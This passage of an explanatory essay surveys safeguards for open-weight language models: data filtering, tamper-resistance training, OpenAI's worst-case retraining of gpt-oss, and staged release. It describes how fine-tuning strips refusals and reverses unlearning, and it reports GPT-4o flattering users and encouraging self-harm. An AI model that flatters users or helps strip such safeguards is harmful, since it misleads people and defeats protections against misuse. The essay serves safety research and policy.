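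Filtering can also be too weak to matter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining text of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, for hazardous content and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. The model still did about as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model trained on half of the biology in a large data set can still learn most of the important facts.

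#### Giving the model what it lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. Scientific papers are much easier to find than bipA, so filtered models have the same weakness as the bacteria that needed DAP, which could get it from their surroundings.

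O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. This seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a model could explain the paper, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that experts search their own field better than other people do, so a model without background knowledge may also search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

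The researchers also trained models on false biology texts, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false texts still exposed the models to enough biology to improve their guesses.

All of these models were small, had far less training than commercial ones, and answered test questions rather than helping anyone with laboratory work. Filtering may also be harder in other fields. Attacking a computer system takes much the same knowledge as defending it, so removing what a model knows about attacks would probably make it worse at defense.

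### Training a model to resist retraining

Other safeguards start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and try to make that knowledge hard to use. One method, circuit breaking, trains an adapter that scrambles the model's internal state when it processes text about the dangerous subject but not when it processes ordinary text. In another, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model and adjusts the original weights so that the retraining achieves less.

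These methods have done poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other researchers attack these defences, even the best withstand only several hundred training updates. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed attempts to make models "unlearn" a subject. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

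Defending a model is difficult partly because an attacker can vary the data, the speed of training and the method, while the defender has usually prepared for only a few combinations. A defence can therefore pass its inventors' tests and fail against a slightly different attack. The filtered models withstood 10,000 updates, but that result also calls for some caution because O'Brien and colleagues were attacking their own models. They have published the models, so others can try stronger attacks.

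It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The public biology test, its accompanying texts and similar material for other subjects cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble. But people can copy a data set as easily as a model, so one person publishing the data might remove this obstacle for everyone.

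Circuit breaking complemented filtering by stopping filtered models from using summaries that the researchers gave them. But it failed once the researchers had also fine-tuned the models, and no combination of safeguards in the study withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

### Retraining your own model for harm

Before releasing a model, developers can test how dangerous retraining could make it, even if they can't prevent others from retraining it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed that an attacker would have skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

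They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they gave it 264 practice challenges that required breaking into a system or decoding hidden information.

The biology results show that testing only the released version can be misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

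OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early.

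OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company examined whether someone could retrain the model to reach the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

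#### What a worst-case test can miss

OpenAI's staff may not have found the most effective attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, that their software tools were simple, and that they did not put the filtered documents back. Attackers will also have better tools a year after release, so even an accurate test result can become too optimistic.

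The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain those models to be harmful. An error like this would make a company more cautious about releasing a model.

Comparing each model only with its predecessors is a bigger problem. Suppose developers publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open one. Ten releases could then raise the best score by 30 points without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend judging the total risk as well as the increase. Their warning matters more now that open models are far stronger than gpt-oss.

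Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, taking one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of malicious retraining, and none reported a staged release or training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and the survey doesn't cover models released in 2026.

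### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give people limited access to a model before publishing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If a developer first runs a model as an online service, it can correct such faults before they become permanent.

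A trial with real users can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up in laboratory tests. A fault that occurs once in a million requests should appear about 10 times in 10 million. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online for 12 days before publishing its weights. Such a period is useful for safety only if the developer looks for problems and is willing to postpone publication.

A trial is less likely to reveal deliberate misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let customers fine-tune a closed model during the trial and watch what they do with it, but anyone with seriously harmful plans would have good reason to wait for the weights and work unobserved. The trial also can't show what people will later make from the model by merging or retraining it. Australia's domestic rabbits would likewise have passed a seventy-year trial before rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

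One intermediate option is a split deployment, in which users run most of the model on their own computers and the developer's servers run the rest. The developer's part works like bipA, the synthetic amino acid that some engineered bacteria need to survive, because the model is useless without it. But the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

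A developer could also tie a model to particular secure hardware, or publish encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted. So far, such encryption can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are tiny by current standards. None of these arrangements is an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole model independently. They can only delay the developer's loss of control.

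### Why containment is weaker for models

Bacteria escape containment through random mutations or genes and nutrients they happen to pick up, but a person trying to undo a model's safeguard can find out what is missing, look for it, and try another method if the first fails. Undoing the safeguard also need not weaken the model, unlike the bacteria that became feeble when they escaped their need for bipA. OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss lost its refusals but kept its abilities.

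Once one person gets around a safeguard, everyone else can also benefit. Suppose it costs $200,000 to restore a dangerous ability to a model, and only one of a million users is willing to pay. If that person uploads the modified model, the other 999,999 can get it for free. The safeguard therefore has to stop the most capable and determined user who is willing to share the result.

Adding more safeguards helps less than one might hope. Bacteria that needed both DAP and thymine escaped as often as those that needed only DAP, so the failure rates of two safeguards can't always be multiplied as if the failures were independent. If they could, two safeguards that each failed in one cell in 100 million would both fail in only one cell in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the rates would be even more misleading for models, because an attacker can remove one safeguard and then work on the next.

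However, many people who weaken a model's safeguards are not attackers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, but it is unlikely to teach the model how to make a biological weapon. Filtering should therefore hold up well in such cases, much as a triploid carp stays sterile in a pond where nobody is trying to breed it.
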